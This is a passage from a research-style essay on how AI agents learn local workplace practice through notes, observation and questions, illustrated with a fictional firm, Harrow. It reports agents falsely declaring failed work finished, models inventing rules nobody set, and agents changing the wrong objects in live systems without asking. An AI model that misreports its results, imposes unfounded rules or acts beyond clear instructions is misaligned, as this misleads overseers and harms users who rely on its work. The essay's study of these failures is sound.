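Even this simple system helped. On 684 web-browsing tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 40.5% of the time without memory and 48.8% with ReasoningBank. Two other models from 2025 gained 7.2 and 4.6 percentage points. On the shopping tasks, adding lessons from failed attempts to those from successful ones raised the success rate from 46.5% to 49.7%. However, *MemGuard* (2026), which let one memory grow over a long series of tasks, found that ReasoningBank only gradually overtook an agent with no memory.

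An agent's growing memory eventually needs shortening, but having a model rewrite it can leave the agent less accurate than it would be with no memory. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from AppWorld, a test in which agents operate everyday apps such as email. One agent's notes had grown to 18,282 tokens, and its accuracy was 66.7%. At the next rewrite, the model cut the notes to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored with no notes.

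Less drastic summaries lose information too. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) points out that a coding agent that compresses months of work into a fixed-size summary will lose details that rarely come up, such as particular configuration values. At Harrow, the December invoice address would be among the first details lost, although remembering such things is a large part of what makes an experienced colleague useful.

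Zhang and colleagues address this by keeping the notes as separate items and never rewriting the whole list. Each item has a count of how often it helped or harmed. After a task, one model draws lessons from the result, another turns them into small additions, and ordinary software merges these into the list and removes duplicates. With this method and some practice beforehand, an agent's average score on AppWorld rose from 42.4% to 59.5%, although nobody gave it the correct answers.

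In *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), agents improve skill files through practice. One agent attempts a practice task using a skill. A second agent reads the log, works out what went wrong, and writes and tests one or two revisions of the skill. A separate reviewer checks each revision. The second agent follows its own skill for improving skills, which it has already improved by the same method. The table shows how often an agent running on GPT-6 Luna then passed 83 tasks from SkillsBench, the collection in which human-chosen skills raised success.

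| Skill | All tasks | Mathematics | Office work | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 36.0% | 68.6% | 28.9% |
| Written by the agent before it tried the task | 42.9% | 36.0% | 67.1% | 17.8% |
| Written by people | 56.4% | 40.0% | 70.0% | 37.8% |
| Improved through practice | 55.9% | 68.0% | 70.0% | 22.2% |
| Improved through practice, using the improved method | 60.7% | 92.0% | 70.0% | 26.7% |

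Without practice, a self-written skill did slightly worse than having no skill, but with practice, self-written skills beat the human-written ones overall. Practice barely helped with office work, though, and slightly hurt in finance. These two fields had only 14 and 9 tasks, so a few tasks could change these results. With an older model, GPT-5.6 Luna, the optimized skills scored 87.1% on office work, compared with 64.3% for the human-written ones.

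### Feedback that offices rarely supply

One of Tao and colleagues' tasks was to export the parts of a 3D model. In one test, an exported shape differed from the correct one by 103.0, when the limit was 0.0002. The optimizing agent traced the error to the way parts inherited their positions from larger groups, and added a script to the skill to handle this correctly. The skill went from failing every trial to passing all five. During practice, the agent could also read the tests and the reference solutions. Tao and colleagues accept that their method suits only tasks whose results software can check reliably.

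A polite email about a late pump has no such test. Zhang and colleagues' finance experiments give an idea of what happens without one. In one, a model labeled figures in financial reports with 70.7% accuracy when it had no notes. With notes, accuracy rose to 76.7% when the model learned the correct answer after each question, but fell to 67.3% when it had to judge its own work, presumably because it had recorded wrong lessons. On a second finance test, which involved calculations, the notes helped even when the model wasn't given the correct answers.

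Tests of memory also tend to provide feedback far faster than an office does. *MetaClaw* (2026) simulates 44 workdays, and in the 30-day part, the agent gets the result of each question before it starts the next. Harrow's customers may take weeks to react. Some will buy their next pump elsewhere without complaining, and nobody will know whether the price or the tone of an email was to blame. Priya learned from the same unreliable feedback, so some of her beliefs about customers are probably wrong, but she can ring a buyer and ask.

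Corrections from account managers would arrive sooner, but they would teach the agent what the managers prefer, which is only a rough guide to what customers want.

### What happens over a longer deployment

Several tests from 2026 follow agents through a series of related tasks. In *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2026) built 18 simulated applications, such as ones for selling railway tickets and booking medical appointments. In each one, an agent worked through 16 to 32 tasks and had to discover where things were and which rules applied. Every agent did the series twice, once keeping its notes and once with its memory cleared after each task. One to three times per series, the researchers changed something, such as a location or a rule, without telling the agent. The table gives scores out of 100 for four of the 20 models.

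| Model | Memory cleared | Memory kept | Memory kept, first task after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 25.9 | 81.1 | 50.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25.9 | 77.5 | 42.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.9 | 75.0 | 46.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 20.1 | 62.5 | 38.2 |

The gains from memory are very large, partly because the researchers limited how much an agent could search during each task. An agent without notes therefore could not look everything up again. Workplaces have similar limits, since colleagues tire of answering the same question, but the limits are rarely as strict.

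Scores fell sharply after each change and then mostly recovered, but the agents' notes recovered more slowly. Huang and colleagues examined 487 cases in which a model had correctly recorded facts that later changed. The notes contained 21% of the new facts after the first affected task and 65% after the fourth. Some of the delay was unavoidable because not every task revealed the change. The agents were better at retaining facts that were still true, and about 90% of those stayed correct in their notes.

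Outdated experience can be worse than none. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a calendar service that listed the people at a meeting under "attendees". The service then renamed this field "guests", and its current description showed the new name. One agent that had used the old version still wrote "attendees". The service accepted the request but saved a meeting with no participants, and the agent told the user that everything was arranged.

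Across four changes that the documentation did not explain, agents with no experience succeeded 63% of the time. Agents with up-to-date experience always succeeded, and those with outdated experience succeeded 23% of the time. Full documentation did little to solve the problem, because experienced agents looked at it in at most 6% of runs. With it available, they reported 347 of their 348 failures as finished work. Telling them about the update barely helped. Checking the saved result did help, but it more than doubled the number of calls to the model.

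Xu and colleagues tested six models, several of them small and cheap, on services designed to accept outdated requests without an error message. More capable models might check more often. Still, this kind of failure could easily happen in an office, where an email system will send a message based on an outdated rule without an error. Psychologists have known since the 1940s that experienced people also cling to familiar methods.

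*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) is closer to real jobs. Professionals wrote its 120 series of five assignments, which cover 89 roles, and later assignments in each series build on earlier ones. To reach the next assignment, an agent has to satisfy every item on a checklist that averages 27 items. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, completed 42.2% of the assignments with one attempt at each, and 47.7% with a hint about what was wrong and a second attempt. It finished all five assignments in 23.3% of the series.

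Those scores show that the jobs are hard, but not how much the agents learned from experience. An agent that fails one assignment never gets the rest of the series, and the researchers did not run the exam with memory cleared between tasks. The software around the model also affects scores. The same six models averaged 28.2% in Hermes-Agent and 16.8% in OpenClaw, though the two systems differ in more than how they handle memory.

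### The dispute over continual learning

Continual learning means improving with experience while keeping what one already knows. In a 2025 essay, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that AI models' inability to learn on the job severely limits their value, because people become useful largely by building up context and learning from their failures. He doubted that written notes could make up for this inability, and compared relying on them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written instructions.

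Others reply that a long context window and good notes are enough. Zhang and colleagues point out that changing notes is generally cheaper than retraining a model, and that people can read the notes and delete anything wrong or confidential. The case for simply adding more text to the context is weaker. *GenericAgent* (2026) argues that models have more trouble finding information in the middle of a longer context, and that irrelevant material competes with relevant material. This may be less of a problem for newer models, since the hundreds of irrelevant files in the WorkWorlds experiment did little harm once an agent had found the right ones.

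*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) takes a position between the two. It agrees that current agents cannot reliably improve over long deployments, but attributes this to systems that paste an agent's history back into the prompt as raw text. It proposes leaving the model unchanged and improving the memory, including the rules for what to keep.

Huang and colleagues' results support the defenders of notes where the knowledge consists of facts and rules. An agent that goes from 26 to 81 by keeping its own notes has learned a good deal, at least in a simulated job. Patel's saxophone analogy better fits skills that people struggle to put into words, such as Priya's judgement of how much to apologize. None of these tests measures that kind of skill, and none compares an agent that keeps notes with one whose weights change as it works.

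Current products also rely mostly on stored notes. All 17 systems in *Continual Learning Exam*, including versions of Claude Code and Codex, kept the model's weights fixed. To change the weights, an organization can have a copy of the model trained further on its own examples, which is called fine-tuning. Developers usually do this in occasional batches, so a correction made on Tuesday would not be in the weights on Wednesday. Training on new material can also overwrite what a network learned earlier, a problem researchers identified in 1989.

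Updating the weights faster might remove some of these drawbacks, but it would depend on the same feedback as notes do. If nobody tells Harrow's agent that Marl Water hated the offer of a partial shipment, training on that week's records could teach it to make the offer again.

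## Can agents learn local practice by watching?

A trainee on Harrow's sales desk could learn about Marl Water before writing to it, by overhearing an account manager apologize for making the customer hire a second crane. People learn a good deal at work by seeing what happens to someone else.

The best-known account of such learning is *Situated Learning* (1991), by the anthropologist Jean Lave and the learning researcher Etienne Wenger. They compared midwives in Yucatán, tailors in Liberia, navigators in the US Navy, supermarket butchers and members of Alcoholics Anonymous. Experienced members often did little formal teaching. Newcomers worked alongside them on small but real tasks, saw how they acted and what they corrected, and took on more as they improved. Lave and Wenger called this "legitimate peripheral participation". It is legitimate because members accept that the newcomer belongs,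 and peripheral because the first tasks are minor and mistakes in them do little harm.

The tailors' apprentices began with the last steps in making a garment, such as hemming and sewing on buttons. Later they learned to sew the pieces together, and finally to cut the cloth. A tailor can easily redo a button, but cloth cut wrongly goes to waste. By the time apprentices started cutting, they had also handled enough finished trousers to know how the pieces had to fit.

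Some apprentice butchers worked in a supermarket that kept them busy wrapping meat where they couldn't see the skilled cutters. They were doing real work, but it taught them little about cutting.

An AI agent could watch in three ways. It could follow work as it happens, for example by reading the sales desk's chat. It could study records that people made for other reasons, such as old emails and orders. Or the company could record its staff at their computers to train agents. Only an agent that follows live work can also try something and see how people react, as an apprentice does.

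### Inferring a rule that nobody states

Team Agent misunderstood many of its teams' conventions even though it could read their chats. We can't tell from the interviews with its users whether it failed to work out those conventions or worked them out but didn't follow them. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separated these two failures using a simple simulated world.

The world is a grid laid out as one of ten public places, such as a café. The model controls a newcomer who has an errand there, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. Ordinary software controls five to nine other characters, who have their own errands. Everyone is subject to a hidden norm. The 50 norms are deliberately arbitrary so that a model can't know them from its training. For example, people may have to leave only by the left door, move only on even-numbered turns, or queue in a zigzag. Characters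 can break the norm, but a red X then appears on the offender for one turn, and the newcomer loses points for its own offences.

The newcomer spends 200 turns in the café, revising a written statement of what it thinks the norm is. At least one other character doesn't follow the norm, so the newcomer can see violations. The researchers then test the newcomer with its last statement, which it can no longer revise. It does three errands in the café and three in an unfamiliar place, all arranged so that the shortest route breaks the norm. It succeeds only if it finishes the errand without a violation.

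| | Success in the café | Success in a new place |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best person on each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% |

Four smaller models never got above 4%. The errands themselves were easy, and Opus 5 reached 95.7% of its goals in the café. GPT-5.6 Sol usually followed the norm once it knew what the norm was, so its main difficulty was working it out.

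Fifty people each tried two of 25 norms, so about four people tried each one. The human figure is the best result on each norm, because the researchers wanted to check that people could solve the tasks. A typical person may have done much worse, so the experiment doesn't show whether people are better at this than Opus 5.

### Learning from one's own mistakes and other people's

The models' statements became more accurate mainly after their own violations. They improved less after another character's violation, and hardly at all after the models had watched others behave correctly. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that characters must keep their distance from anyone in a different-coloured shirt. Over the next 56 turns, other characters broke this supposed rule 173 times without getting a red X, but the model did not drop the rule until it was penalized itself. Most human participants reported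 relying on watching others, either alone or together with their own mistakes.

Some of this difference may come from how the researchers presented the evidence. The prompt stated the newcomer's own penalties in words, while other characters' penalties appeared only in the picture. The model saw only the last ten turns, plus a record of its own older offences. But the text gave other characters' positions on every turn, so the presentation explains less of the failure to learn from correct behaviour.

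Models also inferred rules that didn't exist. When the researchers broke Opus 5's final statements into separate rules, 43% were unsupported additions. For one norm about queueing, Opus 5 described the queue correctly but added a required exit route and several areas to keep out of. This kind of mistake would be hard to spot in an office, because an agent that wrongly believed it needed the production head's approval for every email would be slow, but nobody would see it break a rule.

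Training helped only a little. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on some of the norms and tested it on others of the same type. Its success rate rose from zero to at most 13.7%, and it still learned almost nothing from watching others. A larger model might gain more.

Norms are in some ways harder to learn in a real office than in this grid. Colleagues may show disapproval by going quiet, or have a private word a week later, and the norms themselves change. But an agent can ask about office norms, and most have some purpose that general knowledge would help it guess. Newer models than these, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, may also be better at learning from others.

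For now, telling an agent a rule looks far more reliable than leaving it to notice the rule. Where nobody has stated the rule, the results support something like the tailors' method, giving the agent small real tasks in which its mistakes do little harm. Harrow's agent could draft delay notices for Priya to correct before anyone sends them, although human trainees may have been learning by drafting the same notices.

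### A support tool that learned from old chats

Records of past work can give an agent many more examples than it could watch live. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied about 5,000 customer-support workers who got an AI assistant at different times. The assistant read each chat and suggested replies, which the worker could use, change or ignore. Its developers had trained it on the company's earlier chats, with labels that identified the best performers. According to Cullen and colleagues, AI firms often ask clients for recordings of their top performers to use in training.

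With the assistant, workers resolved about 15% more issues per hour. The gain was around 30% for the least skilled and least experienced, while the best and most experienced workers got only slightly faster and their quality fell a little. Workers who had the assistant and two months of experience did about as well as those with more than six months and no assistant. Some of the benefit lasted when the software was down, so the workers had apparently learned from its suggestions. In effect, the company's best workers were passing on their methods to newcomers through the assistant.

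The company introduced the tool in 2020 and 2021 using a model from the GPT-3 family, so it is very old by current standards. An agent can now read old conversations in its context window and work out a method from them without extra training, much as GPT-4o did with the maths tutors' conversations. The study can't show how well such an agent would do by itself, because a person always decided what to send.

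Customer support also suits this method unusually well because it has three features that Priya's work mostly lacks. The whole exchange is in text, customers bring the same problems repeatedly, and it is usually clear within minutes whether a reply helped.

### What the archive leaves out

AI developers want records of other kinds of work too. eWeek's *Inside OpenAI's New Experiment* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked contractors to upload work from their current or previous jobs, so that it could test its systems on real tasks. But a finished document contains much less about how someone did the job than a support chat does.

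An agent that learns a practice by watching often doesn't learn the reasons for it. Suppose Harrow's agent compared the factory's finishing dates with the dates that the sales desk quoted on 300 past orders. It would find that the quoted date was nearly always four working days later, and so discover the unwritten rule, but it wouldn't learn that the four days are for inspection. If Harrow then bought equipment that cut inspection to one day, the agent would have no reason to connect the new equipment with the four-day gap.

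Records also rarely include options that people rejected. Priya may have considered offering Calder a discount and decided that the buyer would then expect one after every delay. The only record is an email with a new date. An agent reading it could easily suggest the discount without knowing that she had already rejected it.

Spoken agreements are missing from the written record unless someone confirms them in writing, and Priya didn't do that when she promised the buyer a phone call. Other information is in writing, but somewhere the agent can't read it. When Cullen and colleagues asked workers, some said they had useful information in their personal email, private chats or AI prompt histories. A company's archive normally wouldn't contain any of these.

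Agents have the most trouble finding out what everyone knew not to do. Suppose nobody at Harrow copies Calder's finance director into emails about delays, because someone once did and it caused a row. The archive contains no recent emails of that kind, but it also contains no emails to Calder in Portuguese, and only the first absence reflects a local rule. An agent can sometimes tell the difference by counting how often people had the chance to do something and didn't. If Harrow offered partial shipments on 60 late orders but never on any of Marl Water's 20, there is probably a reason. The models in *NormGym* were very bad at this kind of inference from other people's ordinary good behaviour.

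### Recording employees at their computers

A recording of someone's screen and keyboard could fill some of these gaps. If Priya typed an offer of a discount and then deleted it, the keystrokes would show an option she rejected. The recording would also show which files she checked before writing, and in what order. It wouldn't include her reasons or a conversation at the next desk.

Companies already have much of the equipment that agents would need to learn by watching. Cullen and colleagues cite a 2024 OECD survey in which about 90% of US firms monitored their workers in some way and 75% collected data from the monitoring. Of the firms that collected data, 90% gave workers no way to opt out. Some automation software also records employees copying data between forms or producing a report, then turns the recording into a program that repeats the steps.

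In April 2026 Meta went further and began recording staff to train general AI models. *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Khaleej Times, describes software for US employees' work computers. The programme, called the Model Capability Initiative, captured mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related apps and websites, along with occasional images of the screen. Meta promised not to use the data to assess performance and mentioned safeguards for sensitive content, but did not explain what they would exclude. Meta also planned to lay off 10% of its workforce the following month.

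Employees could not opt out at first. In June, after more than 1,500 of them had signed a petition, Meta let them pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and apply for a full exemption, according to The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked*. Meta suspended the programme later that month. Allwork.Space's *Meta pauses employee activity tracking program over data security concerns* (2026), another Reuters report, explains that all of Meta's staff could access the sensitive data the programme had collected.

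Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), citing *Business Insider*, reports that the exposed data included private conversations. Employees had warned that the software might capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details. Some also feared that Meta would use the data to build their replacements. By September the petition had more than 1,800 signatures and the programme was still suspended. Meta indicated that participation would be optional if the programme returned, but had not disclosed whether it had used the data to train any model.

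So the programme offers no evidence yet about how much an agent can learn from such recordings. Meta's stated aim was to make its models better at things like using dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts, which work much the same way at any company and have little to do with local knowledge.

The same recordings would also contain local practice, mixed with everything else on the screen. That makes them hard to use safely, because the details an agent most needs about a customer are often ones that Harrow would not want other staff to see. Employees may also work differently when they know they are being recorded. The aircraft mechanics who kept unofficial notes of their workarounds might well have followed the manual while being recorded, and an agent trained on the recording would have learned the work as imagined.

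Another of Meta's plans is closer to apprenticeship. In a separate memo, its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, described a future in which agents do most of the work and staff direct and review it. He wanted the agents to "automatically see where we felt the need to intervene" and do better next time. Meta would then collect corrections to the agents' own work, the kind of evidence that models in *NormGym* used best, and would need to record far less of everything else its staff do.

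A correction can still be ambiguous. If Priya changes the agent's date from the 12th to the 18th, the agent can see that the 12th was wrong, but not why. She might have allowed four working days for inspection, plus a weekend, or she might know that Calder's plant is closed until the 18th.

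## When should an agent ask, and whom?

Harrow's agent could ask Priya why she changed the date, and she could say in one sentence whether she was allowing for inspection or for the closure of Calder's plant. But she would have to stop what she was doing to reply, and an agent that asked about every correction could easily take up more of her time than it saved. Human newcomers have the same problem, and researchers have been studying since the 1980s how they deal with it.

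### How newcomers find things out

In a 1983 article, the management researchers Susan Ashford and Larry Cummings argued that employees seek feedback instead of waiting for it. They may ask directly or watch for signs, such as which of their drafts come back with many corrections. Asking takes effort and can be embarrassing, while watching can lead them to the wrong conclusion.

*Information Seeking During Organizational Entry* (Miller and Jablin, 1991) described a wider range of tactics. Suppose a new salesperson at Harrow wants to know whether he may quote a date without approval. He could ask his manager directly, drop a hint, or ask a colleague. He could steer a chat over lunch towards the subject, or watch what other people do. Or he could quote a date without approval and see whether anyone objects, a tactic known as testing limits. In *An experimental study of newcomers’ information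 seeking behaviors during organizational entry*, newcomers used five distinct tactics: open questions, indirect questions, third parties, observation and testing. Their choice depended partly on how much asking would hurt them socially.

In *Newcomer Information-Seeking*, Morrison (1993) surveyed 205 new accountants one, three and six months into their jobs. They got technical information mostly by asking and other information mostly by watching. Those who sought information more often tended to perform better and be more satisfied, though people who are settling in well may find it easier to ask.

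An agent probably needs to do nearly the opposite. It already has much of the technical knowledge that the accountants asked about, but the models in *NormGym* learned very little by watching. So an agent has good reason to ask questions a tactful newcomer would avoid, such as who really has to approve a new date.

### What a question costs

Asking has at least four drawbacks: the effort of working out what to ask, the wait for an answer, the demand on a colleague's attention, and the risk of looking incompetent. For people, the last can matter a great deal. Moring's *Newcomer information seeking* reviews research in which newcomers preferred watching to asking because a direct question might make them seem annoying or ignorant. But a good question can also make someone look interested and responsible.

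An agent has little reputation to protect, and it can write a question in seconds. It can often work on something else while it waits, although the customer may not want to wait. But its question takes as much of Priya's attention as a trainee's would. Minnikin, Beck and Shen point out in *Why do you ask?* that research on feedback has concentrated on the person seeking it, so the demands on the person answering have been studied less.

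Asking also becomes more disruptive as the number of questions grows. A trainee can see that Priya is on the phone and save three questions for later, but five agents working for different teams could each interrupt her within ten minutes. People who get too many requests may also stop reading them carefully. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that Claude Code users approve 93% of its permission requests. Most of those requests may well deserve approval, but someone who approves that many could easily miss one they should reject.

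### A rule for deciding

Suppose Harrow's agent plans to quote the date in the order system. This default guess is wrong with probability *p*, and acting on a wrong guess causes a loss of *L*. Asking a colleague costs *c*, and the answer would prevent that loss with probability *r*.

If the agent goes ahead without asking, the average loss is *p* × *L*. If it asks, Harrow pays *c* and still suffers the loss whenever the answer doesn't prevent it, so the average cost is *c* + *p* × *L* × (1 − *r*). Asking is therefore worthwhile when

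*p* × *L* × *r* > *c*

Suppose the guess has a 20% chance of being wrong, a wrong date costs £500 in apologies and rearranged deliveries, an answer would prevent that loss nine times out of ten, and asking takes £15 of the sales desk's time. The expected saving from asking is 0.2 × £500 × 0.9, or £90, which is well above £15, so the agent should ask. If the guess has only a 2% chance of being wrong, the expected saving falls to £9 and the agent should go ahead without asking. The break-even point is about a 3.3% chance of being wrong.

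The rule fails if the agent misjudges *p*. Suppose the true chance of error is 20% but the agent estimates 2%. It calculates that a question is worth only £9, so it doesn't ask, and it loses £100 on average. Asking would have reduced the average cost to £25. Telling the agent to apply the rule more carefully wouldn't help, because its arithmetic is already correct.

A question that isn't worth asking for one order can also be worth asking when the answer applies to several. If an agent can store the answer and would otherwise make the same mistake on two orders, even a 2% chance of error makes the question worth £18, more than it costs. The four-day rule applies to every order Harrow ships, so it is worth asking about once, early on.

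Nobody at Harrow could measure these quantities exactly, but the rule still shows what a company can change. Searching the files before asking may answer the question for less than £15. An agent can also state its assumption and carry on. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) lists this as one of three responses to vague requests, along with asking and not noticing that anything is missing. Harrow's agent could draft the email and add a note telling Priya that it took the date straight from the order system. Reading a note takes less attention than answering a question, but the note helps only if Priya reads it before the email goes out.

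### Agents that don't notice the gap

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents recognize when a request lacks something they need. They took 500 real programming tasks with complete descriptions and had GPT-4o write a vaguer version of each. GPT-4o also played the user and answered questions using only the complete description.

When the agents had to ask questions, they solved up to 74% more of the vague tasks than they did without asking. Claude Sonnet 4's success rate on these tasks reached 89% of its rate with complete descriptions. But the models almost never asked when they weren't required to.

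In another experiment, agents got either a vague or a complete description and could choose whether to ask questions. Some got a neutral instruction (they could ask if anything was unclear) and others a strong one (asking was critical to success). The table shows how often they made each kind of mistake.

| Model | Vague task, didn't ask (neutral) | Vague task, didn't ask (strong) | Complete task, asked anyway (neutral) | Complete task, asked anyway (strong) |
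|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 18% | 8% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 10% | 0% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 6% | 46% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Encouragement made Llama ask questions about nearly everything, including tasks that needed none, and had no effect on Qwen. Only Claude Sonnet 4 improved on both measures. The researchers counted only questions asked in the first three turns, so they would have missed an agent that noticed a gap later.

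These models are now old, but newer ones still miss gaps in requests. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, in each of four programs for running agents. They wrote a complete request for each of 48 tasks, then removed or blurred the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or the constraints (such as which files were off limits). The table shows results for complete requests and for those with something removed.

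| Missing from the request | Finished the task | Finished it without breaking a constraint | Estimate if someone had answered the agents' questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 76.5% | – |
| The goal | 13.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| The context | 21.0% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| The constraints | 77.5% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Agents got no replies to their questions in this experiment. For the last column, whenever an agent asked a question during a run, the researchers replaced that run's result with the agent's average result on the complete request.

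An agent can usually tell that it needs more information when a request lacks a goal, but a request that lacks only the constraints looks complete. The agents therefore finished as often as ever, and they broke a rule every time they finished. They also rarely asked questions, so answering them would hardly have helped. The agents broke a rule every time partly because the scoring held them to rules that nobody had told them, and a human contractor might have broken many of the same rules. But an employer has the same problem with unwritten rules. Given a properly formatted date from the order system, Harrow's agent would be like an agent that wrongly believes *p* is small.

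The software around the model also affects how often it asks. In three of the four programs, agents asked something in about 9 to 11% of the incomplete tasks, compared with 27% in NullClaw.

### Agents that ignore the stakes

An agent that followed the rule would ask more often when a mistake would do more damage. Ji and colleagues tested this with 69 routine tasks in running software, such as deleting an old code branch or restarting a service. They wrote 32 versions of each instruction, varying how clearly it stated the action, how clearly it identified the object, and whether a mistake would stay contained or affect a shared or live system. The agents could act without asking permission.

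Agents acted in 65.5% of low-stakes runs and 64.0% of high-stakes runs. Even Claude Code running on Haiku 4.5, one of the more cautious combinations, asked questions only slightly more often when the stakes were high (47.1% of runs, compared with 42.0% when they were low).

The agents reacted more when the object was unclear, but not nearly enough. When the instruction named exactly what to change, 67.9% of the runs in which an agent acted were fully correct. With the vaguest descriptions, such as "the old one", only 8.6% were, and in 75.1% the agent changed something it shouldn't have. Across the five combinations of model and software, the agent chose the wrong object or went too far in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which it acted.

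Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing object gives an agent an obvious question to ask, such as which of three branches to delete, while danger alone doesn't point to a missing fact. That is plausible, but an agent could still ask for confirmation, and the rule would often require it to. At Harrow, if a wrong date could cost £5,000 in contract penalties, a 2% chance of error would make a question that costs £15 worth £90.

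Several of these models were small, and the high-stakes wording may have been too subtle for some of them. Stronger models may respond to it better. Until someone shows that they do, it is safer for a company to decide for itself which actions are dangerous and have software require approval for them. This also reduces the number of requests, since the agent doesn't need to ask about other actions.

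### Questions that waste the answer

Simply making agents ask more questions would reduce *r*, the chance that an answer helps. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes agents that turn plain-language questions into database queries. When left to decide how many questions to ask, they often stopped before they had resolved everything that was unclear. When told to ask two, they asked mostly about real ambiguities. When told to ask ten, they uncovered more, but about half of their questions wasted the user's time. On average, they asked 4.8 useful questions, 2.9 about things that didn't matter and 1.8 that the user couldn't answer.

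Agents can ask fewer questions if they prepare better. In Vijayvargiya and colleagues' experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 4.0 questions per task and Qwen 3 Coder averaged 6.0, but they obtained about the same amount of information. Claude read the code first and asked only about what it couldn't find there. Qwen asked straight away, sometimes about which files to change, and then searched for the same files itself. DeepSeek-v2 often asked about technical details that the person reporting a fault wouldn't know.

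If the agent at Harrow asked Priya, "How should I handle this order?", she would have to think through the whole job. She could answer a more specific question in a few seconds: "The order system gives the 12th. Is that the date you quote to customers?" Her answer would probably reveal the four-day rule. But the agent would have to suspect that the date she quotes might differ from the one in the system to ask this.

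Developers can also train agents to judge when to ask. *CLEAT* (2026) trains an agent to weigh the value of a question. In one test, the trained agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and judged correctly whether to ask in about 84% of all cases. Those instructions were visibly vague, so the result doesn't show that such training would help when an instruction looks complete but an unstated local rule applies.

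### Who knows what

A good question is useless if it goes to the wrong person. In long-standing groups, people usually know whom to ask. In the 1980s, the psychologist Daniel Wegner called this shared understanding of who knows what "transactive memory". In a couple, one partner may remember the birthdays and the other the insurance. Each knows what the other remembers, so neither has to know both, and they pass new information to whoever handles that subject.

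*Group Versus Individual Training and Group Performance*, a 1995 paper by Liang, Moreland and Argote, tested whether groups perform better when their members train together. Students learned to assemble a radio from a kit, either in the groups of three they would later work in or alone. A week later, each group had to recall the procedure and then build a radio together. The groups that had trained together remembered more and made fewer mistakes. Videos showed that their members divided up what to remember, coordinated more smoothly and trusted one another's knowledge more, and these differences statistically accounted for their advantage.

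A follow-up by Moreland and Myaskovsky in 2000 is more encouraging for agents, which rarely train alongside anyone. Some students again trained alone, but then received written information about what each member of their group was good at. Their groups did about as well as those that had trained together. So a written account of who knows what can replace shared experience, at least for a small group and a simple task.

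Later reviews, including one by Ren and Argote in 2011, generally find that teams with better-developed transactive memory perform better. Much of the workplace evidence comes from surveys, though, and members of successful teams may overstate how well they know one another's strengths.

### How an agent could find the right person

An agent could get this information from several sources, none of them fully reliable.

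| Source | What it could tell Harrow's agent | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Staff directory | Priya manages the Calder account | Nobody may have updated it since the accounts last changed hands |
| Authorship records | Who wrote the inspection procedure | The author may have left, or only typed up someone else's decision |
| Past answers | Who gave a correct answer about inspection last month | The agent may keep interrupting the most helpful person |
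| Referrals | The sales desk suggests asking the factory planner | People also refer questions elsewhere to get rid of them |

The main weakness of directories is upkeep. Sundaresan argues that people stop maintaining them when they get busy, and that this is the main reason transactive memory hasn't spread beyond small, stable teams. Expert-finding systems reduce the work by inferring who knows what from documents and email records. They can suggest whom to ask, but someone still has to do the asking. They also work poorly where teams use different names for the same thing, because a search for one name misses the people who use the other.

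An agent also has to distinguish between people who know the answer and those with the authority to decide. Anyone on Harrow's sales desk can explain the four working days, but only the sales manager can approve a new date. An organization chart shows formal authority but not who handles what from day to day, which is how Team Agent came to tag a vice president in 16 bugs.

### Tests with simulated colleagues

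Few benchmarks give an agent colleagues to ask. Hsu and Lu (2026) built one that does in *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve*, and ran each of its 18 customer-service tasks in three ways. In the simplest, the agent had all the tools it needed to look up and change orders. In another, it had to work through one simulated colleague who had all the tools. In the hardest, six colleagues each had different information and tools, and the agent had to find out who could do what.

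Across four models, the average success rate was 83% with direct access, 74% through one colleague and 45% through six. The oldest model, GPT-5.2, dropped 63 percentage points between one colleague and six. GPT-5.6 Sol dropped 11 points, which could be due to chance with so few tasks. It had the highest success rate with six colleagues, at 65%. With six colleagues, the agents took about 26 actions per task, around twice as many as in the other arrangements, and asked five to seven questions per task of people who couldn't answer them.

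The agents had more trouble getting information from the right colleague than finding that colleague. In 72 of the 118 failures with six colleagues, the agent had approached someone who had the information it needed but didn't get it. In only 12 had it never approached that person. Hsu and Lu could not tell whether the agents asked badly or the colleagues, who were also played by a language model, answered badly. They also made the task unusually hard by having the colleagues never refer the agent to anyone else, as people in a real office normally would.

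In simulations by Zuin and colleagues, an agent documenting a database table could use referrals, but it still made an average of about 9 contacts in companies of 20 people and 36 in companies of 200. If each contact cost £15, as in the Harrow example, documenting one table in a large company would cost £540. Repeating the inquiries a month later would cost as much again, unless the agent had stored what it learned about who knew what.

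### Asking a colleague's agent

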